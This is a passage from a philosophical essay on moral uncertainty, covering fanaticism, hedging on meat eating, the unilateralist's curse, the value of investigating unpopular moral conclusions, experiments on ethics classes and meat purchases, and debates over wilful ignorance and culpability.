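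Bob and the meat eater also differ in whom their caution burdens. If Bob refuses to teach Sue, the burden falls on her, though she has no reason to share his doubt. If the meat eater orders lentils, she bears nearly all of the burden herself. Expected choiceworthiness can reflect this difference, because there is a fairly high chance that Bob would be wronging Sue and very little chance that ordering lentils wrongs anyone. So a person can think Harman is right about Bob and still think the meat eater should hedge.

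If Harman and Weatherson are right about both cases, the meat eater's 10% credence that eating meat is wrong gives her no reason to order the lentils. But it doesn't make ordering the steak permissible either. On their view, that depends on whether eating meat is actually wrong, which she doesn't know.

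## How far should moral uncertainty push someone to break with accepted norms?

If Harman and Weatherson are wrong and moral doubts should affect what people do, a 10% credence that eating meat is wrong may be enough reason for the meat eater to order lentils. But the same reasoning can support much stranger conduct based on a much smaller doubt.

### Tiny credences in vast stakes

Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend and will be late unless she cuts across a lawn. A stranger tells her that treading on grass is a billion times as wrong as breaking a promise. She gives his theory a credence of one in a million. A millionth of a billion is 1,000, so if she weights each theory by her credence in it, crossing the lawn is as bad as breaking 1,000 promises, and she should walk round it and break her promise. If she says her credence is really one in a billion, the stranger can claim that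 treading on grass is a trillion times as wrong, and she should still walk round.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Treading on grass could also be enormously good, but that would cancel out the possibility that it is enormously bad only if she thought the two equally likely. She has no reason to think her credences match exactly. If one is a millionth and the other is nine tenths of a millionth, the difference is still worth 100 broken promises.

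Under some moral theories, certain acts are infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which implies he should lie, but gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory under which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong under that theory, 1% of that wrong is still infinite, so Doug should let the ten people die.

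Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that Doug might have to accept this result, or that he shouldn't give such a theory more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. On the standard understanding, a credence of zero means that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, yet he would surely reconsider if everyone whose judgment he respects became an absolutist after long reflection. Accepting the result doesn't help either, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options are then infinitely bad in expectation, so he can't use expected value to choose between them.

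### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should treat any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't fear dying within the next day, though the chance is about that large. Under this rule, the woman may cross the lawn. But small risks add up. A factory owner who ignored a one-in-20,000 chance of killing a worker each day would have a 63% chance of killing at least one over 20,000 days. Like the favourite-theory view, the rule also depends on how finely a person divides her theories. She would ignore a credence of one in 1,000 that insects matter if she split it equally among 20 reasons why they might. The rule also doesn't help Doug, because 1% is far above Buffon's threshold.

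Another remedy is to limit how much can be at stake on any theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes choices depend oddly on the past. If the value of saving lives has a ceiling, and people have already saved enough lives to nearly reach it, saving a million more would add hardly any value.

Normalising theories, by giving each the same spread of values, also limits the effect of the stranger's theory. With a credence of one in a million, it has roughly a millionth of the influence. However, normalising can remove real differences in stakes. Someone who comes to believe that strangers matter as much as her own family may reasonably think that more now depends on what she does, but equal spreads cannot reflect that increase.

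MacAskill and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with absolutism. Doug could treat it as a theory that only ranks options, so that lying is worse than not lying but not by any amount. Its vote would then be weighted by his 1% credence, and it would lose. An absolutist would object that this leaves out the theory's main point, that no good consequence can make up for a lie. Alternatively, Doug could assume that avoiding the lie, rather than saving a life, matters equally on both theories. On utilitarianism, saving the ten matters 1,000 times as much as avoiding the lie, so it would now matter 1,000 times as much as avoiding the lie does on absolutism. Doug needn't be sure that this comparison is right, because he should lie even if he gives this version of utilitarianism only about a thousandth of the credence he gives absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the original comparison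 seems more natural to them.

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. In a parliament of 100, the meat eater would have 90 delegates who think eating meat is permissible and ten who think it gravely wrong. The ten could offer to support the majority on everything else in return for a vegetarian diet. The theory about grass would have no delegate. But the result depends on which questions the delegates settle together. If meat is the only question, the ten have nothing to trade and lose the vote, and she goes on eating it however grave the possible wrong. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have worked out a version that uses the mathematics of bargaining. It has to specify what happens if bargaining fails, and different answers can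 lead to different choices.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises outside moral uncertainty. Nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter, and MacAskill and colleagues think no one has found a wholly satisfactory way to handle such possibilities. So fanaticism is no better a reason to ignore moral risks than to ignore the risk of a car crash. It is, however, a good reason to distrust a calculation when nearly all of the result comes from a theory one hardly believes. A 10% credence that eating meat is gravely wrong is well above that level.

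### A one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that when people are unsure whether a being matters for its own sake, they should give it at least some consideration in decisions that affect it if the chance that it matters is at least one in a thousand. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024) summarises this argument from his book *The Moral Circle* (2025). He thinks all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this standard. He leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and whether beings more likely to matter deserve more consideration.

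This can sound like a small demand. Suppose an orchard owner's spray kills ten million insects, and that if insects matter at all, each matters a millionth as much as a person. If the chance that insects matter is one in a thousand, Sebo's minimum, then there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that spraying is as bad as killing ten people. Most people would want a good reason to take that risk.

With larger numbers, the consequences are radical. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) starts from an estimate of about ten quintillion living insects. If moral concern should be proportional to the capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has even a millionth of a human's capacity, insects together matter as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Multiplying that by one in a thousand still leaves ten billion, slightly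 more than the world's human population.

Sebo thinks humanity may still prioritise itself over insects and other beings to some extent, partly because people must look after themselves before they can support others, but that it should work towards doing much more for those beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that his principles allow such mild advice. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh human interests, they say, telling people to favour themselves a little less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. One of the two is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather revise the principles.

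They also criticise a chapter title in Sebo's book, "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". Taken literally, the title would require people to treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm as a certainty. It would also differ from ordinary weighing of risks. Paying 10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 means paying twice the expected loss of 5. Sebo stays neutral between this kind of precaution and weighting each being by its chance of mattering, so the criticism is weaker against his threshold, which requires only some consideration.

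The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether the chance that a bee matters is one in 500 or one in 5,000. It would also be odd if a being just below the threshold deserved no moral consideration. Sebo claims only that the threshold should be no higher than one in a thousand, so he can accept a lower one, but lowering it brings his view closer to fanaticism.

### When no option is safe

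The woman by the lawn at least knew which option the stranger considered safe, but many public questions have no safe option. Williams gives the example of war. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars and killing people without justification, or too few and leaving people under tyrants whom it has a duty to remove. A government that stays out of a war because fighting might be wrong still risks doing wrong, since it may have a duty to intervene.

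A court can likewise punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but here a compromise can limit the damage. Suppose a judge thinks a robber is equally likely to deserve four years or twelve, and that doubling an error makes it four times as wrong. An eight-year sentence is off by four years on either view, a wrong of 16 (four squared). A sentence of four or twelve years has a 50% chance of being off by eight years, a wrong of 64, so its expected wrong is 32. Compromise works much worse in war, because half an army may kill many people and still leave the tyrant in power.

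Williams considers whether a society could avoid serious wrongdoing by doing only what survival requires, or even by letting itself die out. This might make it less likely to commit anything like murder or slavery, but it would certainly fail in any duty to make the world better. A society also can't hedge against everything, because money spent on conserving forests can't also feed starving people.

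Not every moral doubt is balanced in this way. MacAskill and colleagues point out that some plausible theories give more weight to a benefit if it goes to someone who is badly off, others give it the same weight whoever receives it, and hardly any give it more weight if it goes to someone who is well off. A doctor who can relieve the same amount of pain in either of two patients can therefore favour the worse-off one without deciding which theory is correct. But a minister considering a war has to judge how likely each mistake is and how many people it would kill.

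### Refraining, giving and harming

Unpopular conclusions also differ in the actions they support. The case against meat implies that a person should refrain from eating it, and Singer's argument about famine implies that she should give. Other conclusions would permit or require her to harm, deceive or coerce someone. Moral uncertainty often favours refraining and giving even if she has low credence in the conclusion, but it can count against harming someone even if her credence is high.

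Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She is 80% sure that only the number of deaths matters, in which case killing him would save a net four lives. She gives the other 20% to the view that killing someone is 50 times as bad as letting someone die. On that view, killing him to save the five is as bad, on balance, as letting 45 people die (50 minus the five saved). The expected gain from killing him is 3.2 lives (80% of 4), and the expected harm is equivalent to letting 9 people die (20% of 45). So she shouldn't kill him, even though she thinks it would probably be right. The answer would change only if, on the second view, killing were less than 21 times as bad as letting die.

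The view that forbids the surgeon from killing the patient gives her little reason not to donate a tenth of her salary to famine relief. MacAskill's colleagues at 80,000 Hours conclude that people who think only consequences matter should still avoid serious violations of rights, and that people who reject that view should put more effort into doing an enormous amount of good.

This reasoning makes harm harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough promised benefit will outweigh any finite wrong. Fanaticism is therefore most dangerous when a theory recommends harming people. Someone who walks around a lawn for a bad reason loses a few minutes, but someone who tortures a prisoner for a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people does something terrible and almost certainly saves no one.

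Harming people for a good cause also requires someone to be right about more things. A person who refuses to buy fur needs to be right only about fur. The activists who released about 6,000 mink from a Hampshire farm in 1998 also had to be right about what the mink would do. The mink killed birds and pets, and many soon died themselves. Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales two years later, but this official support for the activists' moral conclusion didn't make the release a good idea. Eugenicists likewise did certain harm to their patients for a supposed benefit that rested mostly on mistaken genetics.

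80,000 Hours advises extra caution about anything that seems clearly wrong from a common-sense perspective. Helping fugitive slaves is a hard test for this advice. Helpers broke the law, lied to slave catchers and took what many of their neighbours considered property. In 1848 a federal court ordered Thomas Garrett, a Quaker in Delaware, to pay heavy penalties for helping a family escape, and he went on helping others. If common sense means the views of one's neighbours, a cautious person in Garrett's position might have turned the family away.

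But sending fugitives back would have meant helping to coerce them. Suppose one of Garrett's neighbours was 90% sure that slavery was permissible. If he was right, hiding a fugitive was a wrong of 5 to the owner. If he was mistaken, sending the fugitive back was a wrong of 100. The expected wrong was then 4.5 for hiding the fugitive and 10 for sending him back, so even a man who thought slavery was probably permissible had good reason to hide the fugitive. The chance of gravely injuring someone should make people cautious, whether or not the injury would break an accepted norm.

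John Brown's 1859 raid on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry is a less clear case. Brown was right that slavery was a monstrous wrong, and he hoped to start an armed uprising against it. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. Someone could be certain that slaves had a right to freedom and still doubt that the raid would free any of them, or that Brown was entitled to risk Shepherd's life.

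### When any one of several people can act

Acting on a disputed conclusion is especially risky when several people could each do so alone. For example, five biologists might each be able to release a gene drive, an engineered genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit. Releasing it would wipe out a predator species to spare its prey from suffering. If the release would do great harm, and each biologist has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that someone releases it. With 20 biologists, the chance is about 88%.

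Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or generally overoptimistic. Each biologist may be as likely to underestimate the benefits as to overestimate them, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In a real case from 1859, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits on his land in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

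If the five biologists voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to less than 1%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, this holds only if their errors are independent. If all five always erred together, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote. If a release instead required unanimity, and each biologist had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, there would be a 41% chance that someone blocked it.

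People who can't consult each other can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to ask what she should believe if everyone else able to act has decided against it. In one of their models, which has four such people, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in her estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore criticises the common idea that the curse affects people no matter how they reason.

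The obvious objection is that many admired people acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have made history go better, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession about conformity against them.

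They also discuss who should have a vote. If only the people able to act can vote, the result leaves out everyone else the act would affect. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers might have voted against Ellsberg, but the public might have voted for him. A poll of Garrett's white neighbours would have left out the people with most at stake, and the family who came to him had already made their wishes clear. Garrett was also deciding about one family, not releasing something that would spread across a continent. The curse matters even less to the meat eater, because if she gives up meat by mistake, everyone else can go on eating it.

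### Comparing the two mistakes

A person considering an unpopular moral conclusion can err by dismissing it when it is true or by acting on it when it is false. How serious each mistake is depends on the conclusion.

| What the conclusion recommends | If it is true and she dismisses it | If it is false and she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up meat | Animals suffer and die for her meals | She misses food she would have enjoyed, and can go back to it |
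| Giving away a tenth of her income | People die whom her money could have saved | She has less to spend, and can stop giving but not recover the money |
| Hiding a fugitive slave | A person goes back to slavery | An owner loses labour to which he was supposedly entitled |
| Wiping out a predator | Its prey go on suffering, and she can still act later | A species is gone and other animals may starve |

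Acting on a moral conclusion has the better expected result when her credence in it is above A ÷ (A + D), where A is how bad it is to act on a false conclusion and D is how bad it is to dismiss a true one. For the meat eater's figures, this threshold is still about 1%. If D and A are both 100, she needs more than 50%. If A is 900 instead, she needs more than 90%. So someone can consistently give up meat when her credence that she should is 10%, and refuse to release a gene drive when her credence that she should release it is 80%.

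In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) argues that decision makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that some being was not sentient, or able to feel things like pleasure or pain. His book opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious and kept a tube in her airway for months without sedating her. Sedation would have done little harm if she had felt nothing. Birch thinks that wrongly denying sentience usually does more harm than wrongly attributing it.

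Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree about Bainbridge but doubt the general claim. How often each mistake happens, and how bad it is, depends on the disputed science. Allowing people to catch fish may do great harm if fish feel pain, but if they don't, a ban takes away people's freedom and perhaps their livelihoods for nothing. A person who gives up fish, like the meat eater who orders lentils, bears the burden herself, so she needs less evidence than a government that bans fishing.

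Reversibility matters because people may learn more later. Releasing a gene drive to wipe out a predator can't be undone, which is a strong reason to wait, even though waiting a year would mean another year of suffering for its prey if the release is right. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If eating meat is wrong, a meat eater who puts off the decision for a year can change her diet afterwards but can't bring back the animals killed to feed her that year.

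Williams wants societies to avoid locking in their present moral views. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. He recommends laws that expire unless legislators who have seen their effects choose to renew them. Such laws would make it safer to try a reform based on a doubtful moral conclusion, provided the reform does nothing irreversible.

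Mistakes also last longer when the people they harm can't make others listen. Americans who disliked Prohibition could vote and complain, and it ended after 13 years. Slaves could do neither safely, and slavery lasted more than two centuries in the territory that became the United States. The patients whom American states sterilised had little more power, and the sterilisations continued for decades.

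## Is there a duty to hear and investigate unpopular moral conclusions?

Laws that expire help a society correct its moral mistakes only if somebody notices the mistakes in time. The same goes for a person's habits. Someone who doubts a practice can continue it, stop it, or find out more before deciding.

### What an answer would be worth

Suppose a dairy farmer thinks there is a 10% chance that her work is gravely wrong. If it is, carrying on is a wrong of size 100. Selling the herd would be a loss to her of 20 whether or not the work is wrong. The expected value is −10 for carrying on and −20 for selling, so she should carry on.

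If she could learn the answer first, she would have a 90% chance of learning that her work is permissible and carrying on, which scores 0, and a 10% chance of learning that it is wrong and selling, which scores −20. Her expected score would be −2, which is 8 better than carrying on in doubt, so she should be willing to give up as much as 8 to find out.

The answer has this value only because it might change what the farmer does. If she would lose 150 by selling the herd, she should keep it whatever she learned, and the answer would be worth nothing. The meat eater has the same 10% credence and the same possible wrong of size 100, but she would lose only 1 by giving up meat, so she should do so without waiting for an answer. An answer could give her at most a 90% chance of being able to eat meat again, which is worth 0.9. The farmer has about nine times as much reason to investigate, because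 she would lose so much more by being cautious.

Inquiry can become less valuable as someone grows more suspicious of a practice. For the farmer, an answer is worth the most when her credence is 20%, which makes the two options equally good. The answer is then worth 16. At 50%, she should sell unless she learns more, and the answer is worth 10.

No amount of reading will make her certain. Suppose her inquiry would lead her to the right answer only some of the time, and is equally reliable whether or not dairy farming is wrong.

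| How often her inquiry gives the right answer | Her credence if it tells against dairy farming | What the inquiry is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 8 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.4 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 65% | 17% | 0 |

In the last row, she would keep farming even if she concluded that dairy farming is wrong, because she wouldn't trust that conclusion enough to sell the herd. With these figures, an inquiry helps her only if it is right at least 69% of the time.

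Harman and Weatherson would reject this reasoning, since they deny that moral doubts affect what a person should do.

### What limits the duty

Even someone who accepts the calculation can't investigate every strange moral claim. If a fair look at one takes 20 hours, a thousand would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Most strange claims also deserve far less credence than 10%. If the farmer's credence were one in a thousand, learning the answer for certain would be worth at most 0.08, and a few evenings of her time might easily be worth more than that.

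The stranger with the theory about treading on grass could try to get round this by claiming that the stakes are so high that even a tiny credence in the theory makes studying it urgent. This is fanaticism again, and it is no more persuasive as a reason to study the theory than as a reason to follow it.

Some questions are also hard to make progress on. Specialists have argued about the Repugnant Conclusion for four decades, and an amateur who reads for a month will probably end up about where she started. The farmer will probably make more progress, because several of her doubts are about facts. She can find out how long cows call for their calves after farmers separate them, and what happens to the male calves.

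A comparison with trespassing suggests how much inquiry to expect of people. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), a walker called Ed strays onto private land. He could have looked up every boundary at the municipal office, but nobody expects walkers to do that. He isn't to blame if he watched for signs and missed one, but he is if the owner marked the boundary well and he paid no attention. Rosen takes this standard from the law of negligence, which requires ordinary prudence rather than every possible precaution.

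Two proposals could supply a well-marked boundary in ethics. *Knowing Better* proposes that people ought to know better when they benefit from their social position at the expense of others and the relevant facts are ordinarily and easily knowable. *You Oughta Know* argues that a person has a duty to acquire knowledge when she has access to it and is aware that it would be enough to make her act rightly. On this view, someone who won't watch a film about slaughterhouses because she suspects it would put her off meat has such a duty.

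Two further signs come from the history of moral arguments and from Moller's work on incentives. A claim deserves a hearing more if its supporters can name someone whom the practice wrongs, and if it has convinced careful people who had something to lose by believing it. It also helps if the argument starts from premises the listener already holds. The Germantown protest met all of these conditions in 1688, and the case against meat meets them now. The theory about grass and Williams's idea that every brain contains a second, enslaved mind meet none of them, although Williams's idea might if someone found a way to question the second mind.

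These signs are only a guide to where a person should spend her time. The French petitioners of 1977 appealed to principles their readers held and could point to three men who had spent years in custody without trial. The commission revising the penal code had good reason to read the petition and then to reject it. A true conclusion can also lack these signs when it concerns victims nobody has yet recognised as victims.

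### Whether studying an argument changes anyone

The farmer may suspect that weeks of reading would not change what she does. She has some reason to, since many ethics professors condemn eating meat and eat it anyway. In the Riverside experiment, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether students who studied Rachels's argument for vegetarianism would buy less meat. Cokelet and Singer expected that they would. Schwitzgebel, who had helped to establish this about professors, expected students to behave the same way.

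The 1,143 students came from four large philosophy classes. About half read Rachels's ten-page article and discussed it for 50 minutes. They also received a link to an optional film with footage from factory farms, which a third of them watched to the end. The others read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the Rachels group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the Singer group.

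Dining-card records showed what 495 of the students bought. In both groups, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, contained meat before the class. Afterwards, contrary to Schwitzgebel's expectation, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat. It stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

Two other results were less encouraging. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes, and in each group only 10% of the students who used it chose a meal without meat. Only 373 students used their vouchers, so the test could have missed a difference of about six percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the dining-card purchases. Students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were also slightly less inclined to avoid luxury spending than students who hadn't, perhaps because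 they resented the demand or had learned how many of their pleasures Singer counts as luxuries.

Every instructor who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups. Schwitzgebel himself suspected that social influence had contributed most to the effect and rational argument least.

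In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students and both vegetarian and meat-eating instructors. This time only about half the students saw the film in class. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions. Opinions shifted even among students of instructors who said they ate meat. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while purchases by 226 students outside the classes didn't change.

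The replication resolves some of the doubts about the first study but is weaker in other ways. Only 113 of the students used their dining cards, so the researchers had about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the first one. The students in the comparison group had never enrolled in the classes, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A third experiment had a similar result. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues report, Andrew Jalil and two other economists gave some students at Occidental College a talk on meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of those students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the year. But in a follow-up that covered three years, Jalil's team estimated a lasting reduction of 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group. Studies of other methods are mostly disappointing. In 2025,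 Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur pooled dozens of experiments on reducing meat consumption and found an average effect of only *d* = 0.07.

So an hour of study can change what some people think and do, though most carry on much as before. It is less clear whether the students learned anything. A student who changed her mind because she liked her instructor has gained little evidence about animals, and a persuasive class on eugenics in 1920 might have changed opinions just as much. The farmer needs an inquiry that would not change her mind if dairy farming were permissible, and none of these experiments could test for that. She can improve her chances of such an inquiry by also reading the best defence of dairy farming. The Riverside students had no such reading, though their instructors presented arguments on both sides.

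### Choosing not to know

People often avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose between two payments for themselves and a stranger. When people could see that one option paid $5 each and the other paid them $6 and the stranger $1, 74% chose $5 each. In another version, people saw their own payments but had to click a button to see the stranger's. Clicking was free, yet 44% didn't click, and most of the people for whom taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1 took the $6.

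Michele Moody-Adams calls choosing not to know what one can and should know "affected ignorance", and she thinks it is the main obstacle to moral progress. *Willful Ignorance* (Wieland, 2016) discusses four of her examples. A torturer calls one of his methods "the parrot's swing". A banker insists on not hearing how her firm makes its profits. A mother doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, and a university administrator refuses to look into a complaint of harassment.

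Their motives differ. On Wieland's reading, the torturer and the banker want to go on as they are, the administrator wants to protect her own image, and the mother loves her son and doesn't want to know that he deals drugs. A meat eater could have any of these motives. She may want to keep eating bacon, to think well of her past, or to keep thinking well of her father, who was a butcher.

Moody-Adams applies the idea to whole societies. She rejects the common excuse that ancient slaveholders grew up where nobody questioned slavery. She argues that anyone who can understand a sentence can also understand its negation, so slaveholders could have asked whether slavery was wrong, and that they profited from not asking.

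Neil Levy objected in 2003 that being able to imagine a world without slaves isn't a reason to take the idea seriously. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, adds the case of Aristotle, who had every motive not to question slavery. He examined objections to it and concluded that some people are slaves by nature. Because of slavery itself, he missed much of the evidence, since an aristocrat seldom dealt with slaves in ways that would show him what they could do. Benson's other case is a man born into slavery and raised to believe that it is a fact of nature, and it would be very strange to say that he chose not to know better.

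Rosen goes further than Benson in excusing people. He describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells captives and splits up their families, in a society where no one has ever thought that slavery might be wrong. The lord may be as reflective and conscientious as anyone could reasonably expect. Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see the truth, and that it is unreasonable to blame a man for not being one. He says the same of Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects would do likewise. Smith treats his daughters unfairly and should apologise and make amends if he can, but Rosen thinks they have no good grounds for blaming him.

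Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle behind these verdicts, that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance. Rosen applies this principle to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of fact.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, accepts the principle for many mistakes of fact. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar, she may be blameless. But Harman argues that many wrongdoers are to blame even though they sincerely think they are doing right and formed their beliefs carefully. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* explains how that could be true of ancient slaveholders, sexists of the 1950s and today's meat eaters. Their ignorance often results from a vice, and a vice is still blameworthy when it is widespread. For example, a slaveholder may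 not know what his slaves feel because he is too callous to wonder.

*Does moral ignorance excuse?* (2024) argues the opposite about supporters of the Confederacy. Anyone who blames them has to explain how they could have acted so badly if they weren't fully ignorant. The paper argues that the plausible explanations imply either that they weren't to blame or that people today have no standing to blame them.

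Rosen and Moody-Adams disagree less about the duty to inquire than their examples suggest. Rosen excuses people only if their ignorance isn't their own fault, and he contrasts the Sumerian lord with Thomas Jefferson, who had the case against slavery available to him. So Rosen can blame someone who refuses to listen. The two philosophers mainly disagree about how hard it was for people in the past to learn better. A meat eater today is more like Jefferson than like the lord, since the case against factory farming has been in print for half a century. If she avoids reading it because she fears it is sound, her ignorance is her own fault and doesn't excuse her.

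### What a society could do

An individual can leave most strange claims to others, but only if someone investigates them. Williams wants societies to make this investigation an urgent priority. He argues that if a society is probably committing some wrong on the scale of slavery without knowing it, discovering that wrong is worth the kind of sacrifice people have made in wars. He compares such a society to a man who is slowly going mad and foresees that he will kill someone. The man does nothing wrong today by going shopping, but he ought to be seeing a psychiatrist.

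The investigation Williams has in mind goes beyond philosophy. One person may know that conscious beings deserve protection, another that dolphins are conscious, and a third how to make a net that dolphins can escape. These discoveries don't help dolphins until somebody combines them and persuades fishermen, or the legislators who regulate them, to act. He doubts that rich countries are good at this last step, since many voters and politicians still reject well-established science on evolution, climate and vaccines.

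A society also has to be able to act on what it learns. If Americans decided to stop farming animals, half a million workers in the meat industry would need new jobs, and farmers would have to replant land that now grows feed. Other discoveries might require compensation for the victims. Williams therefore wants governments to build up reserves for moral emergencies, as they do for military ones, and avoid large debts. He would apply the same thinking to construction, since many American towns are impossible to live in without a car and would have to be rebuilt almost completely if people found a strong moral reason to give up cars.

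Besides the Corwin Amendment, Williams criticises Prohibition as too hard to reverse. Congress could have proposed an amendment that merely gave it the power to ban alcohol. Instead it put the ban itself into the Constitution, so later legislators, who had seen its effects, needed another amendment to repeal it.

Williams would also consider much harsher measures if they would speed up moral progress. These include lower living standards to pay for science and education, less privacy so that researchers could gather more data, schools that concentrate on the most talented children, and a health system that puts keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old or easing the suffering of the dying. He admits that such extreme measures might themselves turn out to be wrongs that a later generation has to reverse, but he still thinks they may be justified in the short run.

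That admission is more damaging than he allows. A society that leaves dying patients in pain to pay for research is certain to harm identifiable people, in return for only a chance of discovering an unknown wrong. Eugenicists asked for much the same bargain. The harm to the patients is also irreversible, which conflicts with Williams's own advice to keep options open. Reserves and reversible laws are much easier to defend, although money held in reserve can't feed people who are hungry now.

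### What should not be up for discussion

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to treat certain questions as open. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote of someone who thinks in advance that it might be right to have an innocent man executed if the consequences were good enough: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She considered it normal for a person to be tempted in a real crisis. But she thought that a decent person doesn't consider such an act an option at all, and that a habit of discussing it as one makes people worse.

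In 1956 Anscombe applied this view by opposing Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. Rosen also uses Truman as an example but reaches nearly the opposite verdict. He thinks that even if bombing Hiroshima was wrong, Truman wasn't to blame if he had weighed the considerations on both sides as carefully as the decision required. Anscombe thought it was already a failure to weigh the killing of innocent people in that way.

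Jeremy Fantl gives a different argument in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). On his account, someone is open-minded towards an argument if she is willing to change her mind when she has studied it, finds each step compelling and can't find a flaw. But people can know that a conclusion is false without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for it. For example, everyone knows that things move, though hardly anyone can refute Zeno's proofs that nothing does. Fantl says that someone who knows an argument is misleading shouldn't be willing to let it persuade her. He also says she shouldn't always engage with it closed-mindedly, since that can mean pretending that she might change her mind. He thinks she should sometimes not engage at all, and that universities should sometimes not invite speakers who make such arguments.

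But a planter in 1800 would have said he knew slavery was permissible. Fantl can answer that the planter didn't know it, because it was false. That is correct, but it would not have helped the planter, because his false certainty felt the same to him as knowledge.

People have much more reason to hear an argument that accuses them of wrongdoing than one that would give them permission to hurt somebody. Anscombe refuses to consider killing an innocent man, and if she is wrong, she misses a chance to do some good. But when the planter refuses to consider that he may already be doing something terrible, his slaves suffer if he is wrong. The distinction isn't perfect, since Bentham's defence of sex between men argued for permission but also accused English judges of hanging people without good reason.

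Open discussion also burdens some people more than others. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002. Singer holds that parents should be allowed to have some severely disabled newborns killed, and Johnson had been such a newborn. In *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003), she described the strain of politely arguing over whether her parents should have had that choice. Most of the audience could listen without that strain. Other disability activists criticised her for treating his view as respectable. An estimate of a debate's value should account for the burden on the people whose standing is being debated.

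In 2012 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published *After-birth Abortion*, in which Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva argued that a newborn, like a fetus, is only a potential person because it can't yet value its own existence. They concluded that killing a newborn should be permissible in every case where abortion is, even if the baby is healthy. Newspapers reported on the paper, and both philosophers received death threats. The journal's editor, Julian Savulescu, defended publication by saying that the journal exists to present well-reasoned arguments from widely accepted premises, not to promote one moral view.

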